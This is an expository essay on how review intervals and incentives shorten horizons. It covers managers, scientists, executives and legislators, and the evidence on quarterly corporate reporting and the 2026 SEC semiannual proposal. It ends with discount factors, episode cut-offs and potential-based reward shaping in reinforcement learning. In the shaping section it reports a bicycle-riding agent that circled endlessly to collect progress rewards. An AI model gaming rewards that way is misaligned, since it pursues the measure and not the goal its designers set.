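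Job insecurity can shorten an agent's horizon even when it has nothing to do with results. Suppose budget cuts are equally likely under either plan to end the agent's job after each period. Both plans are then at risk, but the short one delivers most of its return before the later cuts. The long plan is better for the agent only if the chance of keeping the job after each period is at least about 75%. If the work would stop too, the principal should make the same calculation. But if a replacement would continue the plan, the agent's horizon is shorter than the principal's.

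### Tolerating early failure

A principal might promise to overlook early failures, and Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, worked out what that promise should contain. In his model, an agent has two periods in which to shirk, use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or try a new method with an unknown chance. The new method is less likely to succeed on the first try, but a success would show that it is probably better than the old one.

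Suppose the conventional method succeeds half the time. The new method has an estimated 43% chance of success on the first try, which rises to 70% if that try succeeds. An agent who tries the new method can keep it after a success and return to the conventional one after a failure. This averages 1.02 successes over two periods, against 1.00 for using the conventional method throughout. The new method is therefore slightly better for the principal, but whether it is better for the agent depends on the terms of the job.

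| Successes the agent can expect to be paid for | New method first | Conventional method throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Both periods count | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Both count, but a first-period failure means dismissal | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Only the second period counts | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The threat of dismissal turns the agent against the new method, and ignoring the first period makes the new method clearly more attractive.

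Manso also takes into account that agents prefer to avoid effort, which makes the principal's problem harder because an agent who loses nothing by failing may stop working. The cheapest contract that gets the agent to explore pays nothing for success in the first period, because paying for early success would favor the conventional method and waiting gives the principal better evidence of what the agent did. The contract rewards success in the second period, so an agent who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the best contract may even pay for an early failure, because failure is then a strong sign that the agent tried the new method.

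In the full model, the threat of dismissal discourages both shirking and exploring, so it helps if the agent is mainly tempted to do nothing and hurts if the agent is mainly tempted to stay with the familiar method. For routine work, Manso finds that it can be optimal to dismiss agents more often than would otherwise be efficient.

A promise to tolerate failure also has to be believable. A series of short contracts cannot reproduce the best long-term contract, and in some cases it cannot get the agent to explore at all. Bank of America had a version of this problem when it set up a team to test new services in 25 branches. It gave the team a target failure rate of 30%, but only 10% of the tests failed in the first year. The team's leader said they were trying to win acceptance within the bank and feared that too many failures would prevent it.

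This is not a reason to review agents less often. Manso considers a principal who sees the first result before the agent does. To encourage exploration, the principal must tell the agent how the first try went, because an agent who does not know that a method has failed cannot know to abandon it. The principal does better to say nothing if the agent is meant to repeat a routine. In this model, exploration therefore calls for both prompt feedback and tolerance for failure, which means short review intervals with little or nothing depending on early results.

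### A lemonade stand with five pay schemes

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested these ideas in a laboratory. Each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, recipe, color and price. A letter from the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district. The most profitable location was the school, but selling there required a very different product, so the first attempts were likely to do badly.

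All participants saw their profit after every period, so the review interval was the same for everyone. The groups differed only in how profits affected their pay and whether they could continue. One group earned a fixed wage, a second earned half of all profits, and a third earned half of the profits from the last 10 periods. Two more groups were paid like the third but had to stop after period 10 if their profits by then were below a set level. In one of these two groups, participants who were stopped received compensation.

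| Pay scheme | Tried other locations, periods 1–10 | At the best location in the final period |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of late profits | 82% | 80% |
| Half of late profits, with risk of termination | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with compensation if stopped | 59% | 65% |

The group that earned nothing from its early profits did best and also had the highest average profit per period, 111 units of the experiment's currency, compared with 102 under the fixed wage and 96 under ordinary profit sharing. These participants still kept working in the first half, spending about as long on each decision as the profit-sharing group. Both groups took longer than participants on a fixed wage, who were also less careful about recording what they had tried.

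The threat of termination removed most of the benefit of ignoring early profits, although only 18% of the participants who faced it without compensation were actually stopped. The effect depends on where the threshold is set. Participants could meet this one by staying in the business district, so the safe choice was obvious. The final-period figures for the last two groups leave out those who were stopped. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone at the end of period 10, compensation no longer made a statistically significant difference to whether participants found the best location, though it still led them to try other locations more often.

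A participant might also take the pay scheme as a hint about the right strategy. To test this, Ederer and Manso showed 70 further participants two schemes and rolled a die to assign each of them one. Of those assigned pay for late profits only, 69% still ended at the school.

The experiment shows that early consequences can discourage people from searching for something better even when the interval stays the same. However, it lasted about an hour, and participants knew exactly when profits would start to matter. Funders and employers can rarely promise this so clearly.

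### Scientists with different funders

American biomedical research offers a close real-world parallel to this experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest public funder of such research, mostly supports specific projects. Its standard grants typically last three to five years, and renewal panels do not easily forgive failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit, appoints scientists for five years and lets them change direction. It usually renews them at least once, and those it drops receive two more years of funding while they look for other support.

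*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) illustrates the risk with the geneticist Mario Capecchi. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised him to drop the most ambitious of three proposed projects. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and later recalled that his funding would have ended if strong data had not arrived in time. He went on to share a Nobel Prize for the work, but scientists who took similar risks and failed are harder to find.

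The study compares HHMI scientists with NIH-funded scientists who worked in the same fields and had won prestigious early-career prizes. According to a summary posted by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), the HHMI group had 73 scientists appointed from 1993 to 1995, and the researchers followed their work through 2006. Azoulay and colleagues looked at how each scientist's output changed after the appointment, and gave more weight to NIH scientists who resembled those HHMI had chosen.

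Azoulay and colleagues estimate that an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers by 39% and the number of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The scientists also took up more novel topics, and a wider range of journals cited their work. They published 35% more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take these flops as a sign of riskier research, but flops made up about the same share of output as before, since total output rose by 39%. The change in topics is better evidence of risk-taking.

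Both the review interval and the stakes differed in this study. HHMI's reviews came later, and the first was lenient, while the second depended much more on performance. HHMI scientists also received richer feedback, more freedom and possibly more money and prestige. The study therefore supports the combination of these features, but cannot show how much of the gain came from the longer interval. HHMI also did not choose its scientists by lottery, so it may have recognized promise that the study's data did not capture.

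### Executives whose shares are about to vest

Companies often pay chief executives in shares and options that they cannot sell or use until a set date, when they "vest". An executive whose shares vest this quarter has more to gain from a high share price now, even though the company still reports to investors at the same quarterly interval.

Executives may sell shares and cut investment at the same time because they have bad news, so the sales are poor evidence of short-termism. Researchers can get around this problem by using vesting dates, which mostly depend on grants made years earlier. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen used these dates in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2016) to study American companies after disclosure rules changed in 2006.

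In quarters when the value of vesting shares and options was one standard deviation higher, executives sold $140,000 more in shares, or 16% of the average amount. Growth in spending on research, buildings and equipment fell by an annualized 0.2% of total assets, or 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. In the same quarters, companies were more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance, and executives tended to sell just after it.

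The cuts do not appear to have been useful corrections by executives who normally invested too much. Edmans and colleagues looked for other signs of greater efficiency, such as lower operating costs relative to sales, and found none. The link was also generally weaker in companies with more large shareholders, who have reason to look beyond current earnings. Boards are unlikely to have scheduled vesting for times when they expected fewer good investments, because the results held when the researchers counted only grants at least two years old, and few boards could plan so precisely that far ahead.

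These tests support the short-termism explanation, but only indirectly. Edmans (2019) acknowledges in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* that it is easier to show that pay changed a decision than to show that the decision reduced long-run value. Flammer and Bansal (2017) did examine value, and found that companies gained value and invested more in innovation after shareholders narrowly approved proposals for long-term executive pay.

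### Legislators with longer terms

Elections are reviews with high stakes, and Argentina has twice used a lottery to decide when legislators face them. After the return to democracy in 1983, voters elected the whole lower house at once. To restore staggered elections, a lottery gave some members two-year terms and others four-year terms. In 2001, the Senate also used a lottery to assign terms of two, four and six years.

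Dal Bó and Rossi (2011), in *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians*, compared legislators who drew long terms in these lotteries with those who drew short ones. Legislators with long terms did more, on measures that included attendance, speeches and bills, which is the opposite of what we would expect if frequent elections kept politicians working. The lotteries changed the interval between elections but not the stake at each one, a seat in the legislature.

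Dal Bó and Rossi found little sign that campaigning had taken up the time of legislators with short terms. They favor an investment explanation, in which effort pays off over several years and a legislator with a short term is less likely to be there to benefit. This is close to the survival calculation above. The random assignment makes the effect of term length unusually credible, but the measures mostly count activity, such as bills introduced, which doesn't show whether legislators chose better long-term policies.

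### Sales quotas and repair workers

Frequent targets can help people who would otherwise give up. A salesperson who is far behind a monthly quota in the third week has little reason to try, but a daily quota resets every morning. Chung, Narayandas and Chang tested this in a field experiment at a retail chain, where some staff switched from monthly to daily quotas (*The Effects of Quota Frequency*, 2021). Weaker salespeople sold more under daily quotas, but the shorter period also shifted sales toward cheaper products, which are easier to sell in a day.

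The switch to a daily quota shortened the review interval, but it also cut the measurement window to one day and tied pay to that day's result. The drift toward cheaper products might therefore have been smaller if the chain had given its staff daily figures but kept paying them on monthly totals.

*The Performance Effect of Feedback Frequency and Detail* (Casas-Arce, Lourenço and Martínez-Jerez, 2017) reports a similar experiment in Spain at Multiasistencia, a company that arranges home repairs for insurers. About 800 plumbers, masons, painters and other workers could earn a monthly bonus that depended partly on customer satisfaction. Some received their satisfaction scores every week and others every month. Within each schedule, some saw a score for each job and others only an average. The bonus period and the amount at stake were the same under both schedules.

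Workers who received detailed monthly reports achieved the highest satisfaction scores. Those who received weekly reports, detailed or not, did no better than workers who received only a monthly average. Detail improved scores when reports came monthly, but weekly delivery canceled the benefit.

Casas-Arce and colleagues conclude that workers with weekly reports did worse because they paid too much attention to the latest report and too little to earlier ones, so they learned less from their results as a whole. Another possible reason is that some workers stopped trying after a bad week because they saw that they had already lost the month's bonus. But a lost bonus cannot explain why workers with weekly reports did worse even in the first week of a new month, when everyone started equally. This happened especially after a bad report in the last week of the month before.

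If so, frequent review can do harm even when nothing new depends on it, because chance strongly affects a week's scores. The frequency of the reports made no difference to measures such as finishing a repair on time, where the workers could see their own results.

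## What happened when companies had to report more often

Many executives say they would give up long-term value to protect their reported earnings. It is harder to tell whether frequent reporting is to blame, because public companies in the same country usually must report on the same schedule. The most useful evidence comes from the few times regulators and stock exchanges changed that schedule.

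### What executives admit

In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed 20. Critics of quarterly reporting often cite its finding that 78% would sacrifice value for the sake of earnings. For example, a footnote in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) describes these executives as willing to sacrifice value to meet a quarterly earnings target.

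Graham and colleagues asked executives how large a sacrifice in value their firm would make "to avoid a bumpy earnings path". Of those who answered, 52% chose a small sacrifice, 24% a moderate one, 2% a large one and 22% none. The question included nothing about quarterly targets or how often companies should report. A company could want smooth earnings even if it reported only once a year.

Graham and colleagues also asked the surveyed executives what their company might do if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% agreed that it might cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% agreed that it might delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value. Only 8% agreed that it might change its accounting assumptions.

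The executives also considered a project that would return 16% a year, at a company whose capital cost 12%. The project was therefore worth doing, but it would reduce that quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. Stock analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with the project | Average chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
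| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The chance of going ahead falls by 21 percentage points when the project would make the company miss a forecast it would otherwise meet. The chance does not rise again when the company is going to miss by 50 cents anyway. This surprised Graham and colleagues, who had expected executives in that position to feel they had little left to lose. Executives seem to worry about the size of a shortfall as well as whether there is one.

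Most of these executives thought they were making the right choice, because they believed investors punish disappointing earnings so severely that sacrificing long-term value could do less harm. This resembles the trap in Stein's model, where a manager who stops inflating earnings ends up worse off.

Only about 10% of the executives approached took part, and people do not always do what they say they would. The survey also has no comparison group of companies that reported less often. Some executives blame reporting frequency directly. Paul Polman, who ended quarterly reports at the consumer goods company Unilever in 2009, said that managers there no longer discussed delaying a product launch to meet quarterly commitments. But he was defending his own decision, and nobody can observe what Unilever would have done otherwise.

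### American companies between 1950 and 1970

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, required annual financial reports from 1934, half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly reports from 1970. The New York Stock Exchange had pressed for quarterly reports since the 1920s, and about 90% of its active domestic companies already published them by the mid-1950s. The American Stock Exchange, a rival that had resisted quarterly reporting, began to press for it in 1962.

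Because these changes were staggered, Kraft and colleagues could compare companies that had to report more often with companies whose schedule stayed the same. They found 545 cases of a forced increase and paired each with a company of similar size, in the same broad industry, that already reported quarterly. They measured how investment changed in each group, using up to five years of data on either side of the increase. A recession that reduced investment equally in both groups would not change the difference between them, so the researchers would not mistake the recession for an effect of reporting.

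Companies that had to report more often cut their yearly spending on buildings and equipment by 1.9% of total assets, relative to the comparison group. Investment fell by 1.5% when measured by growth in fixed assets. The average company in the study's wider sample spent 8.6% of its assets on buildings and equipment each year, so the 1.9% cut was more than a fifth of the usual amount. The cut was about as large in the third to fifth years as in the first two, which suggests that companies gave up projects instead of postponing them.

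In the two years before the increase, investment followed similar trends in the two groups. To explain the result, an unrelated shock would also have to coincide with the changes in all three years, 1955, 1962 and 1970. When the researchers used stricter definitions of a forced increase, they found falls of between 1.7% and 2.4%.

The companies that had to start reporting more often had been investing more than the comparison group, and afterwards the two groups invested at about the same rate. This could mean that quarterly reports had already held back investment in the comparison group. It could also mean that the companies that had to change were young and fast-growing, and invested less as they matured. Kraft and colleagues tested the second explanation by adjusting for each company's age and accumulated profits, and the result hardly changed.

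The companies in the study had also kept to less frequent reports until they had to change. They may have had the most to lose from quarterly reporting, in which case the average company would have reacted less.

### Short-termism or less waste

A fall in investment can be beneficial. If managers had been spending too much, more frequent reporting might have exposed the waste and stopped it. Kraft and colleagues looked for outcomes that would distinguish this explanation from short-termism.

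| Outcome | If companies cut waste | If companies became short-termist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit relative to assets | Rises | Falls | Little change for two years, then 1.4 percentage points lower |
| Sales growth | Falls or stays the same | Falls | 4.9 points lower for two years, then 5.8 points lower |
| Industries where investment falls | No clear prediction | Those where investment pays slowly | Only those where investment pays slowly |

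In the first test, companies' profit fell relative to their assets. If the companies had stopped wasting money, this ratio should have risen, because they would have earned about the same profit from fewer assets. Sales relative to assets also fell, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

These results fit short-termism better than they fit a successful effort to cut waste. They do not rule out that the companies' prospects had worsened for some other reason, which could also have made them invest less, grow more slowly and earn less.

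Kraft and colleagues also compared industries by how quickly investments produced income. For each industry, they estimated how much operating income an investment brought in during each of the next six years. On average, about 26% of the six-year total arrived in the first year. In the half of industries where the first-year share was lowest, companies that had to report more often cut investment by about 3% of assets. In the other half, investment did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

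Gigler's model of frequent reporting would predict this pattern, because an early report does the most damage to a project whose returns come late. A general decline in prospects could explain the pattern only if it affected the slow industries and not the fast ones. The estimates of payoff speed were rough, so some industries were probably in the wrong half, but random errors would tend to hide a difference between the halves.

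Kraft and colleagues also found no change in short-term assets such as cash, inventories and unpaid customer bills. One might expect a broad campaign against waste to reduce some of these too.

Kraft and colleagues note that an earlier study of the same rule changes found companies could raise money more cheaply afterwards, because investors demanded less compensation for uncertainty. Investment fell even though cheaper funding should have encouraged it.

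The study covers only physical assets, because more than 80% of the observations lacked figures for research spending. The researchers also had no data on managers' pay or shareholdings, so they could not check whether the fall was larger where managers had more at stake in the current share price. The later research on share vesting measured that stake directly, but in companies that all reported quarterly.

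### Europe's quarterly statements

The European Union also made companies report more often, but it required much less from them. A 2004 directive introduced "interim management statements", which had to explain important events and describe the company's financial position in general terms. European legislators had rejected compulsory quarterly accounts, partly because they feared short-termism. The rule took effect in the United Kingdom in 2007, and the UK regulator dropped it in November 2014.

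Ernstberger, Link and co-authors (2016) found that companies manipulated their real activities more under this rule, meaning that they changed what the business did, rather than its accounting, to improve their figures. A company slightly short of its target might put off buying laboratory equipment or training its scientists. It might also produce more than it can sell, which spreads fixed costs over more units and makes each one look cheaper.

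In *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting*, Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2019) question that finding. The earlier study used a commercial database that fills in missing quarters automatically. If a company reports £10 million for a half-year, the database may record £5 million for each quarter, even though the company published no quarterly figures. The comparison companies also came from other countries, so national differences could have affected the result. Nallareddy and colleagues checked by hand how often each UK company reported, repeated the analysis for the UK, and found no increase in manipulation. This weakens the earlier finding but does not refute it for the rest of Europe.

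Nallareddy and colleagues also studied investment, using a method similar to that of Kraft and colleagues. They compared UK companies that had to start issuing quarterly statements with companies that already did so voluntarily. The rule had virtually no effect on spending on buildings and equipment, research or intangible assets. The financial crisis began soon after the rule took effect, but the result was the same when the researchers replaced the crisis years with 2011 to 2013.

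The content of the statements probably explains much of the contrast with the United States. In 2008, 94% of the companies that had to start reporting quarterly issued statements that did not give both sales and earnings figures. Nallareddy and colleagues read a random sample of 100 companies' statements from 2010 and found that only 10 included both an income statement and a balance sheet. Another 47 gave other figures, such as industry measures, but no earnings or sales, and 36 were descriptive.

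The rule made reports more common, but it also led some companies to publish less than before, which made quarterly earnings figures rarer. Among companies that had reported quarterly by choice, the share giving both sales and earnings fell from 52% in 2005 to 19% in 2010.

Most of these statements did not include quarterly earnings, so they gave managers little short-term signal to inflate. The UK result therefore does not contradict the American one, and Kraft and colleagues make the same point. Nallareddy and colleagues also found no effect on investment when they looked separately at companies that published quarterly figures, but few of the companies that had to switch published such figures, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

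Another reason the UK change was smaller is that British companies already reported every half-year, whereas some of the American companies had reported only once a year.

Koo and co-authors, however, found that quarterly reporting can curb short-termism. Kraft and colleagues accept that this is possible in theory, because better-informed investors may fund good projects that a company could not otherwise afford, and closer scrutiny may push managers to take on long-term projects they would prefer to avoid. Frequent reports could therefore help a company that is short of money or has a complacent manager, but harm one whose manager worries too much about the share price.

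### The proposal to let American companies report twice a year

In September 2025, President Trump called for companies to report every six months instead of every quarter, so they could focus on the long term. The SEC proposed a rule on May 5, 2026 (Cohen, Downes and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*). Under the proposal, a company could replace its three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report by ticking a box on its annual report, and could change that choice a year later. Companies that did nothing would continue to report quarterly.

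The SEC estimates that the rule would bring about $394 million a year in benefits and about $159 million in costs, according to MFA (2026), a trade association for hedge funds and other investment firms. Supporters also argue that a 90-day cycle suits some businesses badly. For example, CFA Institute notes that drug companies told the SEC that their work takes years and that investors care more about clinical results than quarterly earnings.

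In *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), a group of accounting researchers support the optional rule and argue that no theory identifies one best reporting frequency for every company. They cite a study of more than 240,000 company filings between 1996 and 2006. About 80% of the quarterly reports came out after the company had announced its earnings, and these reports barely moved share prices.

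This suggests that investors would lose little if the formal reports became less frequent. But it also weakens the case that the rule would reduce short-termism. If the earnings announcement moves the share price, managers at a company that drops the formal report but keeps the announcement face the same pressure.

Cohen and colleagues expect that many companies that switch to less frequent reporting will still publish quarterly figures, at least at first, and note that loan agreements often require these figures anyway. In the UK, almost two years after the quarterly requirement ended, only 9% of the companies that Nallareddy and colleagues studied had stopped quarterly reporting, and those that did tended to lose analyst coverage. A model by Edmans, Heinle and Huang offers a reason, as Kraft and colleagues explain. Managers might all do better if they could promise to disclose less, but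 investors don't believe they will keep the promise.

Opponents worry more about what investors would lose. *Shadow SEC Statement No. 8* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) points out that American companies have no general duty to announce important news promptly. Regular reports make them answer a fixed set of questions, so longer gaps between reports matter more than they would in a country with such a duty. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* that CFA Institute and two organizations for financial advisers warned of wider information gaps and higher costs for investors.

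Four professors at the Wharton School also criticized the proposal in *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, November 24, 2026), arguing that it overstates the benefits of half-yearly reporting and understates the harms. One of them, Richard Lambert, co-wrote a theoretical paper that the SEC used in its analysis of how disclosure affects companies and investors.

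Both sides can also cite studies of investment. Kraft and colleagues concluded that their results supported Europe's decision to end compulsory quarterly reporting. Opponents of the American proposal can reply that investment in the UK did not change when the requirement began or when it ended. CFA Institute, which opposes the proposal, helped fund the UK study. Neither study closely matches the proposal, since Kraft and colleagues studied companies more than 50 years ago and the UK study covers reports that mostly lacked quarterly accounts.

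Public comments overwhelmingly opposed the SEC's semi-annual reporting proposal. In *SEC Semi-Annual Reporting Proposal Tracker*, Zach (2026) used AI models to classify the letters and found only 9 supporters among an early batch of 273. The news site Corporate Compliance Insights reported that the SEC had received hundreds of thousands of comments by August 10, with less than 1% in favor. The few supporters most often mentioned the cost of compliance. However, people who write to a regulator are not a representative sample, and the count is better evidence of the politics of the rule than of its likely effects.

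The same site noted press reports that the SEC would probably go ahead with some version of the rule. The Wharton professors were still discussing it as a proposal in late November, and the SEC does not appear to have adopted a final rule as of early December 2026.

If it does, the results will be hard to interpret, because companies will choose their own schedule and those that choose half-yearly reports may differ from the rest in their plans or in what they want to hide. Kraft and colleagues largely avoided this problem because the companies they studied had no choice of schedule.

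### How far the company evidence extends

When a company moves from annual to quarterly accounts, the review interval and the measurement window (the period each report covers) both shrink from twelve months to three, so the American study cannot separate their effects. The UK rule shortened the interval, mostly without adding earnings figures for a shorter window, and investment did not fall. The window may therefore matter more than the interval, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

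Company reports also go to outsiders, who know little about the company's plans and can sell their shares at any time. Directors and senior managers usually see internal figures much more often than quarterly, and they can ask why a figure is low. None of these rules changed how often they saw those figures. The studies therefore provide little evidence about frequent review by a principal who knows the plan and intends to stay until the work is finished.

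The intervals in these studies range from three months to a year, so the results are not evidence that monthly or daily reviews would do proportionally more harm. The results for slow and fast industries suggest that an interval's length matters mainly relative to how long the work takes to pay off. A quarterly review comes very early for a factory that will take five years to earn back its cost, whereas a week-long job is already finished by then.

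## Discount factors and cut-off episodes in reinforcement learning

Researchers who study managers have to infer how much those managers care about late results. In reinforcement learning, the designer picks that weight and writes it into the training program. The usual tool is the discount factor, written γ, which multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Training then strengthens the actions that lead to a higher discounted return:

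r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ the reward for the second, and so on.

When γ is 1, a late reward counts as much as an early one, and when γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. Some researchers recommend the second setting, called myopic optimisation, for safety. For values in between, designers often convert γ into an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps, which is the sum of the weights on all rewards, 1 + γ + γ² + …. If γ is 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, because their weight shrinks gradually. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%.

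Some papers use "effective horizon" to mean something else. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) use it to mean roughly how many steps an algorithm must search ahead in a given task to find the best next action. This number depends on the task as well as the discount factor.

### The discount factor at which the long plan wins

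Suppose the training reward in each period of the four-period example equals that period's return. The discounted return is then 4 + 3γ + 2γ² + γ³ for the short plan and γ + 5γ² + 10γ³ for the long plan.

| γ | Effective horizon, in periods | Short plan | Long plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 10 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.0 | 12.2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 7.80 | 7.78 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
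| 0.5 | 2 | 6.1 | 3.0 |

The long plan is better only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.75, which corresponds to an effective horizon of four periods. The threshold was the same for the agent facing budget cuts, for whom the long plan became worthwhile when the chance of keeping the job was about 75% per period.

The threshold depends on the rewards. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) give a two-step example in which one choice gives a reward of 0.5 at each step and the other gives nothing and then 2. The second choice is better if γ is above 1/3. They also cite Blackwell's 1962 result that every task of limited length has a threshold above which any plan that is best under discounting also has the highest total reward. However, designers seldom know where the threshold is.

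Tessler and Mannor show what can happen when the discount factor γ is below the threshold. In their example, an agent has to cross a small grid. It receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal, except in a puddle in the middle, where the reward is −0.5 per step. The best route has a total reward of −6.5. When γ is below about 0.7, the policy with the highest discounted reward is to stay in the puddle, which gives a total reward of −11.

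The threshold also depends on how many steps each period takes. If each period of the four-period job takes 10 steps and the reward comes at the end of the period, γ has to be above 0.972 for the agent to prefer the long plan. If each period takes 100 steps, γ has to be above 0.997. Giving an agent longer jobs, or dividing the same job into smaller steps, therefore shortens its horizon relative to the job if γ stays the same.

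### Episodes that stop before the results arrive

Training can also favor the short plan without discounting (γ = 1). An episode is one complete run in training, after which no further reward counts, and designers often end episodes at a fixed time limit. If episodes of the four-period job end after period 3, the short plan's reward totals 9 and the long plan's totals 6, so training strengthens the short plan.

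The remedy is to add an estimate of the reward that would have come after the cut-off. If the program estimates that the short plan had 1 still to come and the long plan had 10, the totals are 10 and 16 again. Reinforcement learning researchers call this bootstrapping, because the estimate comes from what the program has learned so far.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) compared two ways of handling a time limit in training, using a grid with two goals, one worth more than the other. An agent whose training treated the time limit as the real end of the task did not learn to always go for the more valuable goal. Another agent, trained with the same learning method, did learn this when its training added the estimated remaining value at the time limit.

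This remedy suits a time limit that exists only for the designer's convenience. If the work really will stop after period 3, no further reward will follow, so the program should add nothing. An agent with a real deadline also needs to know how much time is left, since the best action may change as the deadline approaches. Tessler and Mannor note that designers can include the remaining time in what the agent observes.

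The estimate also has to come from experience. In a grid, an agent that reaches a square just before the time limit may have reached it sooner in other episodes and learned what usually follows. But if every episode of the four-period job starts at period 1 and stops after period 3, the agent never observes the return of 10, so bootstrapping has no data on which to base an estimate of it.

The estimate also doesn't help if it cannot distinguish the two plans. If it assigned both the average remaining value, 5.5, the short plan would still score higher, with a total of 14.5 against 11.5. Investors in Stein's and Gigler's models had the same problem, because they could not see which choice the manager had made.

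### Bonuses for being ahead

A full-length episode without discounting can still favor the short plan if it includes interim rewards. Suppose each of the first three reviews adds a bonus of 3 to whichever plan is ahead. The short plan gets all three, for a total of 19, while the long plan totals 16. Any bonus above 2 per review would put the short plan ahead.

Designers add interim rewards because a system rewarded only at the end has little to learn from until it happens to succeed. But the system may then pursue the interim rewards instead of the final goal. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 case in which researchers trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a destination and rewarded it for progress. The agent learned to ride in circles. This can happen when an agent is rewarded for moving toward the destination but not penalized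 for moving away, because each lap then adds to its total reward.

### Interim rewards that cancel out

The bicycle problem disappears if the penalty for moving away from the goal equals the reward for moving closer, because a full circle then gives no net reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) generalizes this idea into a rule known as potential-based shaping.

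The designer first gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential. A state is the agent's situation at one moment, including anything from the past that affects what can happen next. The potential might be a rough guess at how promising the situation is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over four steps, from the starting state s₀ to the final state s₄, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

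[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + γ³[γΦ(s₄) − Φ(s₃)].

Each potential between the start and the end appears twice, with the same power of γ but opposite signs. These terms cancel, leaving γ⁴Φ(s₄) − Φ(s₀). If the potential of every final state is 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. All plans begin in s₀, so the extra rewards change every plan's return by the same amount and don't affect which plan is best.

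The bonus of 3 for being ahead can take this form if γ is 1 and the potential is 3 whenever the agent's plan is ahead and 0 otherwise, including at the start and the end. The agent then receives 3 when it takes the lead and −3 when it loses the lead or finishes while ahead.

| Extra reward for the short plan | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 at each of the first three reviews | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
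| Potential-based version | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The short plan's total is 10 again and the long plan's is still 16, even though this potential favors the wrong plan for most of the job. An interim reward can therefore be a poor guide to final value and still be harmless, as long as later deductions cancel it.

The γ in the extra reward must be the same as the γ in the agent's discounted return, so that later deductions are large enough to cancel earlier gains after discounting. If the agent discounts at 0.9 but the designer sets the extra reward to Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the short plan gains 3 at once and later loses 3, which is worth only 2.19 after discounting. This leaves the short plan with a net gain of 0.81.

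The potential must also depend only on the state, and it must be 0 wherever an episode can end. If a failed review can end the job early, the reward given for raising the potential must be deducted there too. Otherwise an agent could gain by raising its potential and then stopping.

Potential-based shaping also preserves the best plan even when the designer wants a different one. If γ is 0.5, the short plan has the higher discounted return, and no potential can reverse that order. Shaping can speed up or slow down learning, but it cannot lengthen a short horizon. The guarantee covers only the best plan, so a badly chosen potential may mislead a system that is still learning.

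Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based rewards are the only kind sure to leave the best plan unchanged if the designer knows nothing more about the task. A designer who knows more can safely use others. For example, a bonus of 1 for being ahead at each of the first three reviews would leave the long plan in front, by 16 to 13, but we can tell this is safe only because we know the returns.

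### Why designers shorten horizons on purpose

Raising γ can keep an agent from choosing a worse plan because of discounting. But it also lengthens the agent's horizon, which makes the agent rely more on forecasts that may be wrong.

Suppose the agent in the four-period example also considers a third plan, which returns nothing in any period but which the agent wrongly expects to return 20 in period 4. With γ at 1, it chooses this plan and earns nothing. With γ at 0.5, the expected 20 is worth only 2.5, so the agent chooses the short plan and earns 10. The long plan would have earned more, but the short horizon kept the agent from choosing the plan that returns nothing.

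In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) worked out when this kind of caution helps. Their agent estimates from data how its environment responds to each action, then chooses the plan that looks best under those estimates. It may plan with a smaller γ than the one that defines success. As γ rises, more plans can be the best choice under some version of the environment. When γ is 0, usually only one plan can be, because the agent always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. With more candidates, the agent is more likely to choose a plan that looks best only because of an error in the estimates.

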